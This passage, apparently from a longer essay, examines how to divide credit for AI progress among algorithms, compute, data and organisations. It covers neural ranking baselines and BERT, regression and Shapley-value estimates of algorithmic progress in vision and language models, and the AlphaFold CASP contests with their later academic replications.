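| Best neural network in the paper | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| RM3 as Lin tuned it | 0.2973 | 0.2991 |

In the first paper, the network's lead disappeared, except for a slight one in the share of relevant documents among the top 20. In the second, tuned RM3 was well ahead of every network. Tuning BM25 alone raised its score from the paper's 0.238 to 0.2528, an increase of more than two-fifths of the best network's reported lead over untuned BM25. However, the second paper included these articles mainly for context, and its main experiments used another collection.

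Lin thought uneven tuning was the biggest reason for the difference. Researchers have little incentive to improve a baseline, since a stronger one makes their own method look less impressive. Programs described as implementing BM25 can also produce quite different rankings, so copying a BM25 score from another paper is risky.

Two papers could be unrepresentative, so Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, collected 109 papers that had used the same articles. A third of them used a baseline that scored below the median entry in the 2004 contest. In 60 per cent, even the best result was below that of RM3 with its default settings. The highest score came from a 2009 paper that used no neural network. Some of the papers had other aims, such as speed, but together they showed no clear improvement in over a decade.

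To test whether neural networks could improve a strong baseline, Yang and colleagues then combined the scores of tuned RM3 with those of five networks, one at a time. Only DRMM made a statistically significant difference, raising average precision from 0.3033 to 0.3152. This gain of 0.012 is about half the 0.024 that DRMM's inventors had reported over BM25. The p-value for the improvement was 0.0032, or 0.016 after multiplying by five to allow for the five attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

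The networks' supporters could reverse Lin's complaint and say that the networks were the ones at a disadvantage, since Yang and colleagues relied on one toolkit's versions of all five and had few labelled queries to train them. But Lin, Nogueira and Yates report in their survey, *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), that a later study with different programs and more networks also found that most networks could not beat well-tuned keyword search on this collection.

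By then there was another import, BERT, a Transformer for language that Google released in October 2018. Google had trained it to fill in hidden words in large amounts of ordinary text, and researchers could adapt it to their own tasks with a modest number of labelled examples. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019), Nogueira and Cho applied it to MS MARCO, a public contest in which programs rank short passages from web pages for real search queries. The contest's score is higher when the first relevant passage appears nearer the top.

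| System | Date of entry | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | | 0.165 |
| IRNet, the best earlier network | 2 January 2019 | 0.281 |
| BERT | 7 January 2019 | 0.359 |

This gain of 28 per cent in five days is much harder to attribute to a weak baseline. IRNet was the leading entry in an open contest, so its developers had a strong incentive to tune it well. At least two other teams confirmed BERT's advantage within weeks. In a separate evaluation of programs from different teams later that year, systems based on BERT did substantially better than earlier networks.

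Nogueira and Cho attributed the improvement to both BERT and the new MS MARCO data, which has a million queries. The queries may explain why neural networks beat BM25 on MS MARCO, but they can't explain why BERT beat IRNet, which competed on the same data. BERT also had pretraining, which used extra text and a great deal of Google's compute. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the Transformer and its pretraining, and doesn't show how much a Transformer would have gained without the pretraining.

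Lin withdrew the criticism in *The neural hype, justified!*, written for the December 2019 issue of the newsletter that had carried the original article. According to Keyaki (2022), in *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク*, a Japanese summary of the episode, Lin accepted that BERT and its relatives had made search substantially better. Some of the evidence came from Lin's own group, in *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval*. Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues trained BERT on relevance judgments from other kinds of text and got state-of-the-art results on news articles. Lin had doubted that neural networks could do this without huge logs of users' searches and clicks.

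Lin's unfavorable results for the networks that came before BERT still stand despite the recantation, as does the later study that confirmed them. Methods called "neural" differed so much that a fair test of one gave little evidence about another.

BERT also used more compute than the method it beat. Keyaki notes that BERT takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as BM25 to answer a query. So most search systems that used BERT first selected promising documents with a keyword method such as BM25, then used BERT only to reorder them. In such a system, the improvement over BM25 measures what BERT adds to the old method.

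## Dividing the gain among several causes by statistics

Ablations, crossed tests and fair baselines all require running the systems again. This is often impossible because the code is lost, as with the SAT solver Siege, or because a company keeps it private. Researchers can instead collect published results for many systems and record each one's score, compute, data, release date and developer. A regression then finds the weights on the other factors that best predict the scores. Each weight estimates how much the score changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

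### Regression on compute alone

The simplest regression has a single cause. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, related performance to computing power in several fields, including these four.

| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
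| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error falls by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |

The last column would be 100 per cent if every point lay exactly on the regression line, and zero if compute gave no help in predicting performance. Compute is the only cause in these regressions, so it gets the credit for anything that rose along with it, and the column can't be read as compute's share of progress. In 2008, for example, the creators of the Go program MoGo ran it on supercomputers after adapting it to Monte Carlo tree search, which was then new. The five protein systems include AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which combined new methods with far more compute. Thompson and colleagues searched about 200 papers on protein prediction and found usable compute figures for only those five systems.

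Any two quantities that rise for decades will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. A standard check is to compare changes instead of levels, to see whether performance rose most when compute rose most. When Thompson and colleagues did this, the share of variation in performance explained by compute fell from 88 to 3 per cent in chess and from 49 to 24 per cent in Go. They point out that this is a harsh test, since programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware. In Go, ten times the compute still went with a gain of 209 Elo points, not far below the 246 found by comparing levels. Compute probably did matter a great deal in Go, but the 88 per cent figure for chess is weak evidence of how much of the improvement in chess came from compute.

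Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on experiments in which engineers gave the same program more compute. Some of these experiments suggest that the regressions overestimate the effect of compute. In one, giving the protein program Rosetta ten times the compute improved its predictions for the hardest proteins by 3 per cent. Even if that means three points on the 100-point scale, it is less than half the 6.7 points in the table. Better methods may account for the rest, although other programs may also benefit more from compute than Rosetta does.

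### An equation with several causes

The obvious remedy is to put the other causes into the regression too. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is

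ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The model's score as a fraction, after a correction for lucky guesses |
| ln(y / (1 − y)) | The log-odds of the score, a scale on which going from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than going from 50 to 55 |
| a | A constant that sets the starting level |
| C | Training compute in FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × pieces of training text |
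| b | The gain in log-odds from ten times the compute, estimated at 0.79 |
| period | The average advantage of models from a later period over those from the first, at equal compute |
| developer | The average advantage of a company's models over those of small developers, at equal compute and in the same period |
| residual | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained for this particular model |

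With b at 0.79, ten times the compute would take a model from 30 to about 49 per cent, or from 85 to about 93 per cent. C accounts for the amount of data, but data quality has no separate term, so its effect is included in the last three terms.

The period and developer terms convert into compute-equivalent gains. Models from the last period, which began in July 2024, have a period term of 0.69. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, so a model from the first period would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to get the same score.

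### Why the order matters

The terms of this equation add up on the log-odds scale but not on the percentage scale, because the same increase in log-odds adds more percentage points in the middle of the range than near the top. Each cause's share of the points therefore depends on the order in which the causes are added. The same problem arose with the invented scores in the first section, which were 40 for the old system, 50 with only the new method, 45 with only the new compute and 80 with both.

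| Order | Points credited to the method | Points credited to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Method first, then compute | 10 | 30 |
| Compute first, then method | 35 | 5 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. The shares always add up to the actual gain, unlike the results of separate ablations. With two causes, each gets half of the interaction, so the method gets its own 10 points plus half of the 25-point interaction.

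For the SAT solvers run on computers from 1999 and 2019, the same calculation attributes 67.5 of the 122 extra formulas to software and 54.5 to hardware.

The split depends on how we list the causes. Suppose the extra compute in the invented example consists of new chips and a new power supply, each useless without the other. If we count them as two causes, there are six orders instead of two, and the method's average falls from 22.5 to 18.3 points. The chips and the power supply together get 21.7, so compute now gets more credit than the method, although none of the scores have changed.

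The researchers in the SAT experiment ran all four combinations, but with a regression, most combinations have never been run, and their scores have to be predicted with the equation. For example, nobody has trained AlexNet with the compute of a 2020 network, so a Shapley value that includes this combination relies on an estimate of how well AlexNet would have done.

### Image recognition after AlexNet

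Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used this approach to explain progress on ImageNet after 2012. They predicted each network's accuracy from its compute, number of training images and year, then calculated Shapley values for pairs of well-known networks. Three of the pairs show how much the results depend on which two networks are compared.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
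|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |

BiT-L is also a residual network, but its developers used many more images and much more compute than ResNet-50 had. The algorithms' share of the gain is smaller in the comparison with BiT-L because the other causes grew so much, and a smaller share doesn't mean that the algorithms had become less useful. A writer can therefore make either algorithms or spending look more important by choosing which model to end the comparison with. The choice of measurement scale matters much less here. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log-odds, the algorithms' share was 65.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 39.9 per cent for BiT-L.

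In this table, "algorithms" means the effect of the year. The regression contains no information about residual connections, so it assigns ResNet-50 the average efficiency of networks from its year, as it would a plain network published on the same day. The 64.9 per cent therefore measures the contribution of roughly three years of average progress relative to the growth in compute, not the contribution of residual connections.

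Even the average is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms doubled the value of a given amount of compute every nine months, but their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 25 months. They assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few networks to estimate each year separately. Such a regression spreads any jump evenly over the whole period, so it is a poor way to date one.

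### A date effect is not a technique

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took the same approach with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They predicted each model's loss from its parameter count, amount of training text and publication date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The final version of the paper kept the eight-month estimate but gave a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months.

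Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation of this trend over about nine years. No comparison in the data shows a gain that large. Over the same years, the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for about 42 per cent of the combined growth and compute for 58 per cent.

The paper also reports Shapley values, which the final version describes as illustrative. They show what happens when a regression leaves out a technique that researchers know to be important.

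| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |

The regression behind the table has no term for a network's design, so the middle row doesn't show that the Transformer's effect was minor. The regression assigns the 2018 Transformer two years of average progress, the same as it would have assigned another LSTM from 2018.

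Ho and colleagues therefore ran another regression with an extra term for Transformers, using data on 103 Transformers and 127 other models. In the final version, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is 9.6 (90 per cent interval 4.3 to 34.5), which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. This is the proper way to test a named technique by regression, but it requires enough systems with and without the technique at similar dates and with similar amounts of compute. The extra term also includes the effect of anything else that users of Transformers tended to do differently.

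The estimate of 9.6 is for about 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute of the largest models at the time. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their experiments to 2023 levels of compute, they got an advantage of 352. It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth, because the extrapolation is long and the regression comes close to assuming that the Transformer's advantage is the same at every scale. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30 for the field's most important design change, so neither alone should settle how much credit it deserves.

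The date term also includes gains that don't come from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues say their regression can't separate better training text from better use of the same text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data accounts for a large fraction of the gains that forecasters attribute to algorithms, but it argues from experience and offers little detailed evidence. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that "algorithmic progress" is "probably a bit of a misnomer" for gains from better algorithms or data.

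A sudden change in the date effect might at least show that something important had happened. Ho and colleagues looked for one by letting the rate of progress differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, but the rate changed little at other cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. The researchers didn't take this as strong evidence of a speed-up, and said they had too little data to rule out a small one.

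### When compute and methods improve together

Suppose each year's new models use ten times as much compute as last year's and score 6 points higher. A regression could credit all 6 points to compute, all 6 to the date, or 3 to each, and each would fit the data equally well. Statisticians call such causes collinear. To separate them, the researcher needs models that depart from the trend, such as small ones from later years or unusually large ones from early years, rather than more models that follow it.

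Real data is less extreme, but the problem is serious for the best models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR uses to measure the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. The time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper's forecast also assumes that investment in compute leads to better algorithms. If so, some of the gain that a regression attributes to the date comes from methods that exist because laboratories had bought more chips.

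Fitting the causes one at a time can still credit one cause with the effect of another. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much time AI models saved people on professional tasks. It compared the improvement over calendar time with the improvement associated with training compute, and attributed 56 per cent of the gain to compute and 44 per cent to algorithms. But if the models trained with more compute also tended to use better methods, the estimated effect of compute includes part of the benefit of those methods, and 56 per cent is too high.

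*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) objects that Ho and colleagues' equation treats all models from the same date as equally efficient, although some laboratories have better methods than others. Laboratories also choose how much compute and data to use after seeing in smaller experiments how good their methods are. The hidden differences in method can therefore be correlated with compute and data, even among models from the same year.

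The direction of the error depends on whether the correlation is positive or negative. Laboratories with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. The regression then attributes gains from skill to data, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. But a laboratory with much better methods may not collect a huge dataset, because it can beat its competitors without one. The regression then underestimates the effect of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

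Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. The true rate of algorithmic progress in the simulation was 45 per cent a year. The regression gave 16.5 per cent when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the exact figures depend on how much the hidden quality varies, which nobody knows.

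There is some evidence that the actual estimate is too high. In controlled experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent that describes how quickly loss falls with more data is about 0.37. In Ho and colleagues' regression, it is about 0.04. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is the effect of a year divided by this exponent, so using 0.37 would make the rate about nine times lower. Taken literally, this would mean that compute requirements halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

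Whitfill suggests two remedies. One is to run experiments in which the researcher randomly assigns the compute or the algorithm. The other is to find an instrument, an outside event that changes how much compute a laboratory uses but does not affect the quality of its methods. A delay at a chip factory might qualify if it held up some laboratories' orders for reasons unrelated to their research.

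### What 809 language models show

The developer term in Mertens and colleagues' equation addresses part of Whitfill's objection by allowing one company to be consistently better than another. The equation can't account for a company whose methods improve faster than everyone else's, or one that gives its best methods the most compute.

Mertens and colleagues also used Shapley values, but to divide up the variation in scores. Compute explained 32 per cent of it, the developer 14 per cent and the period about 7 per cent, leaving a residual of 47 per cent. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45 per cent. For frontier models, the highest-scoring of each period, they attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute.

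The developer terms vary widely. At equal compute and in the same period, DeepSeek's models performed as if they had 2.3 times the compute of small developers' models, and Microsoft's as if they had 60.5 times. Mertens and colleagues call this advantage "secret sauce" and say it might include fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, stronger models used as teachers, and engineering skill. The regression can't show which of these matters. Teacher models are a particular problem because the student's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

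Some of the developer terms are also very imprecise. OpenAI's is equivalent to giving a small developer about ten times as much compute, but a rough 95 per cent interval runs from one-fifth as much to more than 500 times as much. The intervals for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide. The data therefore can't show whether these three companies used their training compute better than small developers did.

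Models from the same company also differ greatly in efficiency. After adjusting for compute and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as if it had 41 times the compute of one at the 10th percentile. On a mathematics test, the spread was 186-fold. If the 41-fold spread is symmetrical, about one model in ten is at least 6.4 times as efficient as its developer's typical model. So if a company imports a technique and its next model performs as well as a typical one with six times the compute, that result alone is weak evidence that the technique caused the gain.

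The spread probably includes a lot besides real differences in efficiency. Many of the 809 entries are modified versions of the same underlying models. On the main leaderboard, 770 models derive from 211. Most of these versions have the same recorded compute as the model they started from, so any difference between their scores becomes part of the residual, including differences caused by training for a particular kind of test.

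Other analyses of such data give far larger estimates of progress than the 7.5-fold gain between periods. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model that reached a score of 15 per cent. The compute it needed fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* followed the most efficient models at each level of ability in a different dataset, and found that the compute they needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving corresponds to a factor of about 2.8 a year. The larger figures describe the best model for its size at each date, whereas a period term describes the average model. The best model may be ahead because of its method, its data, its developer and some luck.

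### The share of one jump

The share of variation that a cause explains across many models can differ greatly from its share of a particular jump. If every model in a sample uses the same technique, it explains none of the variation between them, even if none of them would work without it. A rarely used technique will also explain little of the variation, even if it greatly helped the few models that used it.

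Mertens and colleagues' equation can also be applied to a single jump. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, scored 30.2 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last period, scored 84.6 per cent and used about 5,000 times as much compute.

| Part of the equation | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Period | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Residual | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

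The parts don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding. Compute, which explained 32 per cent of the variation across all the models, accounts for more than all of this jump. The negative residual means GPT-4.5 did worse than the other terms predict. With the same residual as Llama, it would have scored about 95 per cent.

One possible reason is that compute brings smaller gains for very large models than the equation assumes. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, the extra compute accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or roughly two-thirds of the jump. Compute would still be the largest cause, but better methods could also have contributed substantially.

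The calculation also depends on a compute figure that OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues took GPT-4.5's size and amount of training data from outside estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. When they excluded all models with such estimates, the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, and compute still contributed the most to the gain.

They also left out ten reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering, because they had no figures for that compute. With these models included, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. A new technique had changed where developers spend their compute, and if an equation includes only training compute, part of the effect of that spending would be counted as better technique.

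## Separating the method from the organisation that brought it

A regression can show that one company's models do better than another's at equal compute, but not whether the company has better methods or better people. To distinguish these explanations, we need cases where somebody used the method without the organisation's resources, or had the resources without the method. Four such comparisons are useful.

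| Comparison | If the results are good | If the results are poor |
|---|---|---|
| A small team with the method | The method doesn't need a large organisation | The method may need more compute or engineering, or the team used it badly |
| A rich newcomer without the method | Resources could explain the jump | Resources alone weren't enough |
| Established groups after they adopt the method | The method explains much of the newcomer's lead | The lead depended on something the newcomer didn't pass on |
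| A later replication on less compute | Running the method doesn't take the original budget, though finding it may have | Scale is part of the cause |

None of these is an experiment, because nobody assigned methods to teams at random. But protein structure prediction offers some version of all four, and an outside body tests all the teams on the same unseen problems.

### The blind contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so researchers have tried for decades to predict it from the sequence of amino acids.

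The main test of protein structure prediction is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), held every two years since 1994. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, the organisers release the sequences of about 100 proteins, or parts of proteins, whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published. Teams have several weeks to submit predictions, and the assessors don't know whose they are judging. Nobody can tune a program on the answers, which removes one of the usual doubts about a record score.

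The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* defines it as

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where Pₙ is the percentage of amino acids that the program places within n ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If a program places 60 per cent of the chain within one ångström, 80 within two, 95 within four and all of it within eight, it scores about 84. A random prediction scores about 20, one with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and one with the fine details right above 90.

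### 2018: a lead over groups that already had the import

Prediction programs use evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. A program can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species and tabulate which pairs tend to change together, and this suggests which pairs are close.

Around 2016, Jinbo Xu's academic group began to treat that table as an image. They fed it to a residual network, the image-recognition design that DeepMind later used in AlphaGo Zero, to predict which pairs were in contact. The technique had therefore reached the field about two years before DeepMind entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold.

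Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also competed in that contest, wrote the fullest account of it. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he estimated that AlphaFold improved the best score on the hardest proteins by about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved it by about one average gain. So the rest of the field achieved more than half of AlphaFold's advance anyway. AlQuraishi warned against relying on these figures, because the trend is based on three contests and the proteins vary in difficulty.

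DeepMind was barely ahead on the task for which academics had imported the network. *A-Prot* gives the percentage of each program's predicted contacts that were right on 43 hard targets from 2018. AlphaFold got 49.7 per cent of its top L predictions right, where L is the length of the protein, and Xu's program got 48.1 per cent. For the top L/5 predictions, the figures were 74.2 and 74.4 per cent respectively. Other university teams also had convolutional networks. One of their programs, MULTICOM, came third of 98 entrants, and *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* credits deep learning with much of MULTICOM's improvement.

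AlphaFold differed more in what it did with the network's output. Its network predicted a probability for each possible range of distances between two amino acids, instead of only whether they touched. DeepMind turned these probabilities into a smooth energy function and used a simple algorithm to adjust the chain until the energy was as low as it could get. Xu had also moved from contacts to distances, apparently independently, but kept only the most likely distance for each pair. Zhang still used contacts but had a much more sophisticated program for assembling the chain. AlQuraishi thought the two groups could perhaps have rivalled AlphaFold by combining what they knew, but they kept their work secret from each other until the contest was over.

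AlQuraishi attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple ideas like these and half to the sophisticated engineering of the distance-predicting network. This is a competitor's informed judgement, and no ablation supports the even split. The near-tie on contacts doesn't rule out the engineering half, because a network can predict exact distances better without predicting contacts better.

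That estimate has no separate share for resources. AlQuraishi thought they contributed by helping DeepMind develop its ideas. Its team of about ten people tried and discarded more complicated designs, and discovered only halfway through the contest that the simple algorithm was good enough. Without the staff and compute to test ideas quickly, the team probably wouldn't have found the simple algorithm.

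If AlQuraishi's estimate was right, academic groups would soon improve substantially, and others could check whether they did. Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues described an academic system called trRosetta in *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations* (2020). It also predicted the angles between amino acids. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports that trRosetta averaged 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1 on 31 of the hardest targets from 2018, compared with 0.587 for the best group in the contest. Du (2021) notes that training trRosetta took less computing than training AlphaFold.

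Reaching AlphaFold's level a little over a year later therefore didn't require DeepMind's budget. But trRosetta's developers tested it after the correct protein structures were public, and they added a new idea by using angles, so the result isn't a pure replication.

### 2020: a new design and a much larger gap

DeepMind returned in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. The next table uses z-scores, which measure how far a prediction is above the average entry, in units of the spread between entries. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives the totals.

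| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets on which DeepMind was best | About a third | 88 of 97 |
| DeepMind's total z-score | 52.8 | 244.0 |
| Runner-up's total z-score | 36.6 | 92.1 |

The 2018 and 2020 totals cover different sets of targets, so only the ratios are worth comparing. DeepMind's total was 1.4 times the runner-up's in 2018 and 2.6 times in 2020.

AlphaFold 2's median GDT score in the CASP14 contest was 92.4. On moderately difficult proteins it scored around 90, while the best of the other teams typically scored 75. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had not expected such accuracy before the end of the decade. The organisers found that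 the proteins were harder than in the previous few contests, so easier proteins can't explain the scores.

By then the rivals had the 2018 methods. *CASP14*, a post on the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog, reports that two of the strongest groups, Zhang's and David Baker's, used many of the first AlphaFold's ideas. Microsoft and Tencent also entered, and neither came close to AlphaFold 2. These two companies are this field's closest examples of rich newcomers without the new method, but the comparison is weak because a company's wealth doesn't show how much it spent on one contest.

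AlphaFold 2 shared little with its predecessor. Its network read the aligned sequences themselves rather than a table of paired mutations, and used attention, the mechanism behind Transformers, to combine information from distant parts of them. It then produced the three-dimensional positions directly, and DeepMind trained all the stages together. Part of the training also came from language models, since the network had to fill in hidden amino acids in its input, much as BERT fills in hidden words. The network's output was also fed back into it for refinement, which resembles earlier work in computer vision.

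Other parts of AlphaFold 2 were DeepMind's own. For example, the network updated its information about pairs of amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between three points have to fit together as a triangle. AlphaFold 2 was therefore only partly imported, and its score doesn't show how much attention would have achieved without the components designed for proteins.

Jumper and colleagues plot the loss of accuracy from removing each of many components and conclude that a variety of mechanisms contributed, so their ablations don't isolate one decisive part either. Two kinds of triangle update, one with attention and one without, each gave high accuracy alone, and using both gave higher accuracy.

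They also found that two large sequence databases, BFD and MGnify, were partly redundant, like AlphaGo's value network and rollouts. Removing BFD lowered the mean GDT score by 0.4 points, removing MGnify lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Even 6.1 points is less than half of DeepMind's roughly 15-point lead on moderately difficult proteins. BFD was also public, and several rival teams used it, so better data is a poor explanation of the lead.

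DeepMind used far more compute than Baker's and Zhang's groups. It trained a model for about 11 days on 128 cores of its specialised chips, which the Oxford post puts at roughly 100 to 200 GPUs. The other two groups said they had used about four GPUs for a couple of weeks, so one training run at DeepMind took roughly 20 to 40 times as much compute as theirs. DeepMind also used 5 to 40 GPUs for hours or days to predict each protein's structure, but Jumper and colleagues later found that dropping the repeated runs made the network eight times faster and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

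The paper has 34 authors, and 18 people shared first authorship of the contest abstract. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind got there first mainly because of the particular people it had, and secondly because of how it organised them. The team consisted of experienced professionals working towards one result, while a university laboratory depends on students and junior researchers who soon leave and need papers of their own.

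### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2 elsewhere

DeepMind's talk at the 2020 conference gave the outline of AlphaFold 2 but few details. Baker's group set out to reproduce AlphaFold 2's accuracy from that outline. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) listed five advances from the talk, including attention and working from the raw sequences, and reported trying different combinations of them. A network that handled sequences and distances in two parallel tracks was already considerably better than the group's 2020 entries, which had used trRosetta. Adding a third track for three-dimensional positions improved it again, and they called the result RoseTTAFold.

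On the 2020 proteins, RoseTTAFold clearly beat the top-ranked groups other than DeepMind but was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. The structures of those proteins were public by then, but RoseTTAFold also beat the other servers in a continuous blind test on 69 proteins in May and June 2021. The RoseTTAFold group had far less hardware than DeepMind. Because of memory limits, it trained the model on pieces of proteins totalling 260 amino acids. One version took about ten minutes on a single GPU to predict the backbone of a protein with fewer than 400 amino acids.

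The same established group improved greatly within months of adopting the new ideas, which is strong evidence that the ideas mattered. Baek and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gap came from smaller models, design differences or less computing per prediction.

A later replication came much closer. DeepMind had released the finished AlphaFold 2 network but not the code to train it. In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, including AlQuraishi, rebuilt the whole design and trained it from scratch. They scored both networks with lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the distances within a predicted structure match the true ones. On almost 200 recent proteins, OpenFold averaged 0.911 and AlphaFold 2 0.913.

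Ahdritz and colleagues then trained new copies on random fractions of the roughly 132,000 known structures. The training runs were short, so the scores are lower.

| System | Structures used for training | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold, full set | About 132,000 | 0.83 |
| OpenFold, 7.6 per cent | 10,000 | Over 0.81 |
| OpenFold, 0.76 per cent | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| First AlphaFold, 2018 contest | Over 100,000 | 0.62 |

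With a hundredth of the structures, the new design scored about as well as the old one. The last row comes from a different and probably harder set of proteins, so the 0.64 doesn't prove that the small copy was better. But the growth in known structures between 2018 and 2020 can hardly explain AlphaFold 2's advance, because a tenth of the known structures would have been nearly enough. The copies had fewer structures to learn from but still had access to huge databases of protein sequences.

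The replication also helps in judging how much compute mattered. Full training took about 50,000 GPU-hours, but OpenFold reached 90 per cent of its final accuracy after 1,500. Four GPUs running for two weeks provide about 1,300. Baker's and Zhang's groups therefore had nearly enough GPU time in 2020 to train a rough version of AlphaFold 2, if they had known how to build it. Their GPUs may have been too slow or had too little memory, and the last 10 per cent matters in a contest where AlphaFold 2 stood out by getting the details right. Even so, the compute needed for the final training run looks like a smaller obstacle than not knowing the design.

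OpenFold wasn't fully independent of DeepMind. According to *OpenProteinSet*, which describes OpenFold's training data, the team used AlphaFold 2's network to predict about 270,000 structures for the main training run. The copies trained on small fractions of the data did not use those predictions.

### Why the two contests support different verdicts

The leading academic groups already had the imported residual network in 2018, so it helps explain why all the groups improved but can't explain why DeepMind beat the others. DeepMind's lead came from engineering and from making better use of the network's output, and academics then overtook DeepMind on a modest budget.

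In 2020 DeepMind's rivals had the older method and the same public structures, but were still far behind. When Baker's group adopted the outline of DeepMind's new design, the group made up much of the difference without DeepMind's staff or chips. The design therefore explains most of the gap in accuracy, while DeepMind's people, organisation and compute better explain why it found the design first.

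Later contests fit this reading, because DeepMind's advantage shrank once everybody had its methods. Elofsson (2025) found in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that DeepMind's newer AlphaFold 3 was slightly better in the 2024 contest than methods based on AlphaFold 2 at predicting how several proteins fit together. The difference disappeared when teams generated very many predictions with AlphaFold 2 and chose among them. A university laboratory ranked first on that task by combining existing deep-learning models and ranking their predictions (Kagaya, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025, *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16*).

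### Weather forecasting: a small team came first

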